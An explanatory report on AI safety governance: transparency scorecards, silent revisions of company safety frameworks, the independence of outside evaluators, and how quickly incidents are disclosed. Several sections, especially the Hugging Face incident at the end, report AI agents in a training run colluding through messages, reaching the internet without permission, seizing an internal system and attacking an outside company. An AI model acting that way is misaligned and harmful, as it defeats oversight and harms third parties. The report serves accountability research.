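Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, studies what happens after models are released. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents and other sources on 13 providers. It covers four practices: sharing information on how people use the models, supporting research on their effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The report rates the progress of the leading companies as one group and everyone else as another, so it gives no ranking of companies to compare with Stanford's.

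Partnership on AI found significant progress by the leaders in sharing usage information, a subject on which companies did badly in the Stanford index. Both findings can be right, because an average can hide a few good performers. Anthropic earned three of the index's five points for usage data in 2025, while Google, Meta and xAI earned none. Partnership on AI's page rates the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. It concludes that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI but still does not know how common serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the extent of most other misuse remains unknown.

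The third scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), is mainly about safety. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts used 37 indicators to give nine companies letter grades in six areas, one of which is information sharing. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

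| Company | Stanford index, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | D |
| Mistral | 18 | F | D− |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |

Anthropic ranks first among these eight companies on every measure. The measures differ most on DeepSeek, which has more than twice xAI's score in the Stanford index but a lower grade from the institute for information sharing. DeepSeek gained many of its Stanford points by describing its model's design and the hardware and time it used for training. The institute's information-sharing indicators cover none of this. Some of them assess whether companies publish their models' instructions and intended behaviour, but most concern voluntary commitments,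 incident reporting, warnings about extreme risks and positions on regulation. A company can get credit for signing the EU Code (xAI signed part of it), for answering the institute's own survey, or for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Such an endorsement shows what a company supports but gives no information about its models.

OpenAI and Google also rank in opposite orders in the two assessments. OpenAI has a slightly higher overall score from the institute (2.28 against 2.01, where a C is 2.0), helped by its safety framework and governance. Google scores higher in the Stanford index, even though OpenAI earned three of the five points for risks and Google only one, because Google earned more points on subjects such as training data and access to the model.

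The institute's grades are easier to compare over time, because it kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two. But each expert's grades are confidential, so readers cannot check them. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and averaging the grades limits each expert's influence.

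The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the release of Astra and Opus 5.5. The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. An F may therefore mean poor practices or little disclosure, a difference that hardly matters for judging disclosure but is needed to judge danger.

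## Checking whether a safety framework has been changed or broken

The Future of Life Institute's experts grade companies partly on their safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite afterward. Anyone relying on a framework needs to know which version is in force, what it replaced and whether the company has followed it.

### From voluntary commitments to safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests. They could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and it didn't require companies to say in advance which test results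 would stop a release.

Safety frameworks were meant to settle that question beforehand. METR proposed the idea, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five of the usual frontier developers, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public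 benefit. They would share more detail with governments and other trusted bodies. Three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI published an update on its voluntary commitments that still linked to the 2023 beta version of its framework.

Neither set of commitments carried penalties.

### How to compare two versions

The first step is to save a dated copy of every version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. The change log for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can no longer check the log against them. The Internet Archive has copies of some lost versions, and the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced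 ones.

The next step is to compare the two texts line by line. Software can mark the edits, but a person has to follow each promise from the old text to the new one, because a promise that seems to have disappeared may have moved to another document. Changing "will" to "aim to" weakens a promise, and changing it to "may" weakens it further. Removing numbers can also make a commitment less precise. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, giving a doubling as its example. In the next version, the company wrote only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

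The next step is to read the company's own account of the revision and note which changes it mentions. Meta openly listed a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high-risk threshold. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, wording that would not lead readers to expect that it had removed a figure. In the 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In 2025 it replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside testing largely to its own discretion, and none of the 12 items in its change log mentions this change.

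A reviewer can classify each change as stronger, weaker or neutral, and record both directions if a promise became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve, which is weaker even if a yearly discussion is enough. The classification doesn't cover whether the company had a good reason for the change.

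The last step is to compare the company's conduct with the text in force on the day it acted. This includes looking for conditions, such as "where feasible" or "if we deem", and working out who decides whether they are met. If only the company can decide, outsiders may never be able to show a breach.

### How many changes companies leave unannounced

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, carried out most of this procedure on a large scale. Zhu collected the public frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after the Seoul summit, together with every change log, announcement and redline (a marked-up copy showing each edit), but could not find three known versions. Seven developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company.

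Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions and coded 710 commitments, counting any statement that bound a company to a practice, however weakly. Zhu classed a change as "material" if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

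Companies published such accounts for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The companies fully announced 36% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or the group it belonged to, but not the substance or direction of the change. They did not mention the remaining 30% at all. The paper's headline figure of 64% "silent" combines the last two groups, so it does not mean that companies hid two-thirds of their changes. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, and the percentages exclude it.

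Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in one revision by Meta. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the 75% to slightly less than half of all changes. Neither figure is weighted by importance, so a promise to halt development counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

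Companies left 70% of the weakenings partly or wholly unannounced, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. They omitted similar shares entirely (33% and 30%), but described the weakenings they did mention more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to conceal anything, since the people who write change logs may simply be more enthusiastic about new measures.

Longer accounts were not clearly better. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Zhu also checked one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, but the accompanying written summaries fully announced only three.

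The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the first pass, and Zhu then examined 244 of the 710 entries individually. Further checks also used Claude models, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and how, but not on whether the company had fully or only partly announced the change. After Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the share of changes with no mention at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the share not fully announced fell only from 67% to 64%. The results also depend on how finely one divides the text. The share not fully announced is 49% when counted by section. Zhu published the coding sheet, so readers can check individual entries.

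### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic clearly promised to pause training under certain conditions. It would monitor each model during training, and if the model became as capable as models that needed a security standard called ASL-3, Anthropic would stop training until the standard was in place. It also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

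Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped both promises. Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic would require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained. The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

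In exchange, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its planned safety work, and promised a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders can easily check that timetable from the publication dates. The reports replaced a rule that required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced the new timetable but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

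Anthropic gave its reasons in a post quoted by Zhu. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that would be difficult but achievable, and it would continue to describe the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. It also preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. The racing argument supports this position, and the new promise is consistent with that argument's conclusion that a company should use a lead to slow down.

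The case against the change is that the promise applies only when rivals are far behind, so it lapses when competition is close and companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. If every developer adopted the same rule and none had a clear lead, none would have to stop, however dangerous their models were. The new rule also fits badly with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds, because that commitment made no exception for competition. Risk reports can't replace a promise to act, because they may show readers that a danger is growing without assuring them that Anthropic will stop.

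Anthropic was open about the most important change, but less so about the rest. Its account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long and contained only three separate items. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic fully announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. One unmentioned change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, but not for this one, which is its largest.

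Anthropic dropped part of its pause commitment in October 2024, before the 2026 change that is usually described as the end of the pause. Its first policy committed the company to pausing or delaying whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the required safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this general pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and, according to Zhu, did not announce the change. A narrower commitment to pause training remained until version 3.0.

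### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two safety frameworks in force: the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy on severe risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain lists four promises as missing from the newer framework. The two frameworks largely support this complaint, but some of the older promises were weaker than the list suggests.

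| Promise | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt development of a model with Critical capabilities | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | No duty to halt; OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | Missing |
| Work with outside testers | OpenAI "will" do so if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" | Weaker, but the older promise was already conditional |
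| Give the Safety Advisory Group defined tasks | The group approves threat models, reviews capability results and assesses safeguards | The group makes recommendations; for details, see an appendix to the older framework | Mostly missing |
| Cover models used internally | Includes significant agents that only staff use | Mainly models released to customers; "in some cases" internal ones that might evade oversight | Narrower |

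The most serious difference is that the newer framework does not promise to halt development. It has three tiers of danger, and for biology and cybersecurity it defines the top tier in almost the same words as the older framework's Critical level. The older framework promises to halt development at that level, though only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards.

In other respects the newer framework is broader. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the older one covers those that could cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though it describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI removed that category from the older one, the Preparedness Framework, in 2025. The newer framework also includes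 a commitment to publish a change log within 30 days of any material update.

The older framework was not a firm guarantee either. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows. One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

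When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI has withdrawn the four promises, but not to the complaint about enforcement, because only the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to SB 53's penalties.

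### Whether OpenAI has updated the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. That update mattered because the company had not yet specified how it would respond at that level, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August 2026, eleven days after it warned about Astra. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. It does not appear to have published a new version since. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but it did not publish the update in time.

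"Expect" is weaker than "will", so this alone is a missed expectation and not a clear breach. The duty to halt development is a stronger promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still paused until they met stricter security requirements, which others already met. The company had also listed safeguards such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights.

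Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether those posts "specified" a Critical standard. The framework has no rule on where or in how much detail OpenAI must do this, so the company can argue that a published list is enough. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the measures when it needed them, although the framework was supposed to provide standards in advance. That objection is sound even if OpenAI technically kept its promise, because an outsider can't tell from a list of measures how well they must work before development can continue.

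### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

If a state can fine a company for breaking its published promises, the company has a reason to publish fewer or vaguer ones. Suppose a developer sincerely intends to halt work on any model that reaches a certain danger level. If it puts this promise in its legal framework, a disagreement about whether a model reached that level could lead to penalties and a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would advise leaving the promise out, since the developer can still halt work without it.

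OpenAI's two frameworks fit this explanation, and so does one change at Anthropic. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described security audits in some detail, including sample-based checks of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Anthropic has since moved this promise to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document written with the law in mind, and made it much less precise. The company now says that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

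But Zhu's figures do not show that the law made companies promise less. In revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. In April 2025, months before California passed the act, OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed. Competition and the prospect of soon having to keep a promise both give companies a reason to loosen it, and both reasons would remain if the penalties were removed.

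Legislators could limit the problem by requiring every framework under SB 53 to state which findings would stop development. A company could then no longer omit this, though it could still set the threshold very high.

Zhu proposes a more modest rule that would require companies to list every material change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment. SB 53 already requires a justification, and the EU Code requires a change log explaining how and why the framework changed, but companies can write both in general terms. Under Zhu's rule, companies could still promise less, but readers would no longer have to compare versions of the framework to find out.

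## Judging the independence of an outside evaluation

Anyone can compare two versions of a company's safety framework, but checking whether the company follows it usually takes evidence that only the company has. An outside evaluator can examine some of that evidence on the public's behalf. Its conclusions are useful only if it saw enough evidence to support them and was free to publish them. The company can influence both what the evaluator sees and what it may publish.

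### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator that has only public access to a model can show that the released product does something dangerous, but not that the model is incapable of it, because a refusal may come from a filter that a more persistent attacker could get around. If the company switches the safeguards off, the evaluator can measure what the model itself can do, and so what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. The evaluator also has to test the model with the safeguards on to judge how well they work.

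Test results may not carry over to other settings, however good the evaluator's access is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, made this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results are less reliable for groups of agents than for single models, because more things can affect the outcome.

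Internal documents, such as training records and monitoring logs, let an evaluator check what a company claims to have done. The company usually chooses which documents to share, so the evaluator also needs to find out what is missing. Interviews can help because the staff who assembled the records can often explain what they left out. They may be guarded, though, if their employer chose them for the interview.

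METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR could therefore assess the companies themselves and not just an upcoming product. But the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

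An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the company, with access close to that of its own risk teams. They can come across evidence they would not have known to request, and can watch decisions being made instead of reading about them later. If they stay long enough and can go where they need to, they are in the best position to judge whether the company follows its own rules in practice.

Evaluators have secrets of their own, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both sides. Some developers have begun to accept the principle of mutual privacy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that "Google cannot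 see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. That month he and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

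At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best practice at the time and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the third, auditors would accept even fewer of the company's assumptions and examine the full range of its systems and procedures. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Audits at the top two levels are not yet possible, for technical and organisational reasons.

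METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 fits the first level best. METR's assessment of the four companies had some features of the second level because it covered more than one product, but METR still depended on what the companies told it. A company that announces an "independent audit" without stating its level gives readers little basis for judging it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies because, for instance, a model might pass every behavioural test while its weights are easy to steal. The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Since companies keep changing their models, a conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks. Each audit would therefore list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions no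 longer applied.

To reconcile this much access with security, the paper proposes giving members of an audit team different levels of access. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material while their colleagues work from less sensitive records. AI tools might summarise material that the company could not safely share at all. An auditor who relies on such a summary has to trust the tool that wrote it, so a summary is a weaker safeguard than letting a few people read the original.

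Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations would probably get more work if its recommendations were adopted. But the paper also recommends creating a body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Evaluators seeking easy work would have little reason to propose this.

### Contract terms that decide independence

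Companies and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately, and outsiders rarely see the result. A few terms matter more than the rest.

**Who chooses the questions.** OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. This is useful, but an evaluator hired to check a company's claims may have no mandate to investigate subjects the company has made no claims about. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors set their own criteria and widen the investigation when they find a problem.

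Who pays for an evaluation can affect its findings even when nobody commits fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing that found that dependence on a client systematically biases findings in favour of the client's management. Its best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. An evaluator's staff may also have personal conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in an AI company or hoping to work for one.

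METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

A company needs some power to redact trade secrets and dangerous details from an outside evaluation. But a person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. A good contract therefore limits the grounds for redaction and lets the evaluator tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters.

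A right to approve the text gives a company more power than a right to redact it. The company can use it to delay a whole report or bargain over its tone without removing any secrets. It can get factual errors corrected without this right, as long as the evaluator must consider its corrections but may reject them.

The last term is whether an evaluator keeps its access after reporting bad findings. A company can quietly punish an evaluator by choosing someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract can guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the findings, but only an outside rule can protect the next contract. Illinois's annual audits will oblige companies to hire an auditor, but companies can still look for a lenient one.

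### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators most of this freedom. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 12 September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access for evaluators. Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" but added that companies should still be able to protect sensitive information.

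According to two unnamed Reuters sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

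The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator would see details that a rival could use. But an employee who watches every interview may discourage colleagues from speaking frankly. A ban on working for two companies would be less harmful if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, because an organisation-wide ban would leave a small evaluator dependent on one company and unable to compare that company with others.

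Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. That exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, and it applies to the evaluators with the least standing to resist pressure. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Whether this amounts to editorial independence depends on how much OpenAI treats as confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract from an unnamed AI company that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. Such clauses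 are normal in the technology industry.

The evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in a letter on 18 September. More than 100 researchers signed it that day and more than 200 eventually did, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators wanted control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they also wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or pay it according to its findings.

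### Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

On the day of the letter, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access "comparable to an employee's". Faculty would test models and safeguards, follow decisions about training and release, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

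Accenture does not appear to meet the letter's condition on commercial business. Nine months earlier, eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported a multi-year alliance between the two companies that included a new Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Anthropic described the first joint product as a way for companies to put Claude Code, its programming tool, at the centre of their software development. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading clients to rely on the models that its subsidiary will evaluate.

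Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly. It cited the urgency of the work and said that pooled or government money should eventually replace its own. A firm of Accenture's size may find it easier than a small nonprofit to risk offending a client, though size did not keep Arthur Andersen independent. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic also said it would work with other evaluators. If one of them had no business with Anthropic and examined the same questions, readers could compare its conclusions with Faculty's.

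When Reuters reported on the talks in October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. Reuters did not establish whether Faculty was one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic could approve.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's agreements

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". In it, the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord has no rules on how the companies should choose evaluators, what evaluators may see or who controls their reports.

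OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but found the access far below the employee-level access Altman had promised. The agreements could fulfill the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise, because a company can satisfy the accord with a short project whose limits it has negotiated.

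| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that only staff use |
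| Goodfire | Signs of unwanted behaviour inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The terms on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it may also prevent the public from learning of one employee's true account.

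Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams and could withhold material to protect its intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) These powers would matter less if the agreements covered whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi found missing from all four. Transluce may come closer to covering this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to examine how test results inform decisions to release models.

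Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to help them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues who are unsure of the rules may now tell evaluators less.

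### How METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation of a frontier developer so far followed the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described their access, limits and incentives in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research.

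The outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already published as a model for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The report can therefore help a reader understand the incident, but not decide whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

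OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. For that visit and the next, it gave them about 285 transcripts, which record what individual AI agents did and how they reasoned. It had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data, returned on 5 and 6 August, and then noted in a second draft that the records were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the work had ended on schedule, the investigators would have seen less than a quarter of these transcripts.

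The investigators tested the final set of transcripts by choosing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts lacked small portions. This test is stronger evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

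The evaluation also depended on OpenAI in a less obvious way. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for this work. An evaluator with another company's model, or more time, could have checked some of the results separately.

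OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. Citing intellectual property, it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some figures and a few names. The investigators state on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but they know who gave the assurance.

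Beyond the redactions, OpenAI's comments led Wijk and colleagues to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. These considerations affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their claims and conclusions.

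The admission makes the investigators more credible, but readers cannot tell which sentences a less cautious investigator would have written differently. No contract term would remove this pressure, because it came from the hope of being invited again. The factual findings deserve more trust than the tone, since the investigators could check many of them against the records. Their hope of being invited again also makes their praise of OpenAI's cooperation weak evidence of how cooperative the company was, though the additional visits and data support it.

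### A checklist for outside evaluations

| What to find out | Reason for less confidence |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the evaluator conclude? | The company cites the work for a broader claim |
| Which model did it test, and were the safeguards on? | The released model or its safeguards differ |
| Who selected the records and the staff for interview? | The company did, and nobody checked for gaps |
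| Who set the questions, and what did they exclude? | The exclusions cover the company's most important failures |
| Who paid, and what other business do the two have? | The evaluator profits from the company's sales or hopes for more work |
| What could the company redact? | It could remove anything confidential, and readers cannot see where |
| Did the company approve the text, or only correct facts? | It could block publication or negotiate the tone |
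| Can the evaluator keep its access after bad findings? | The company can end the work or decline to renew it |
| How long did the work last, and when did it end? | The evaluator had only days, or the company has since changed the model |

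## Working out how soon an incident was disclosed

Outside evaluators can investigate an incident only after they hear about it, and the company usually knows first. A company may call its disclosure prompt while a critic calls it late, and both can be right if they are counting from different days. To judge the delay, an outsider needs five dates:

- the event itself;
- the first internal sign, when an alarm or a member of staff picked up something wrong;
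- the company's understanding, when it knew that its model had probably affected someone outside;
- notice to the victim or to an authority;
- public disclosure, by whoever made it first.

A long gap between the event and the company's first sign of it suggests poor monitoring. If the company then takes a long time to understand what happened, the investigation may have been difficult, or staff may have dismissed an alarm. Once the company understands what happened, any delay in telling the victim is mostly its own choice.

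The outsider should also ask who disclosed the incident first and what prompted them. A company that discloses an incident only after a victim or journalist has made it public might otherwise have said nothing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message asking other agents for a file, and others soon joined in, which OpenAI had not intended. Investigators found the evidence of this afterwards. The earliest staff observation that OpenAI reports was around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the messages and some agents reaching the internet without permission.

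OpenAI had two more warnings before the attack. On 27 June an alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

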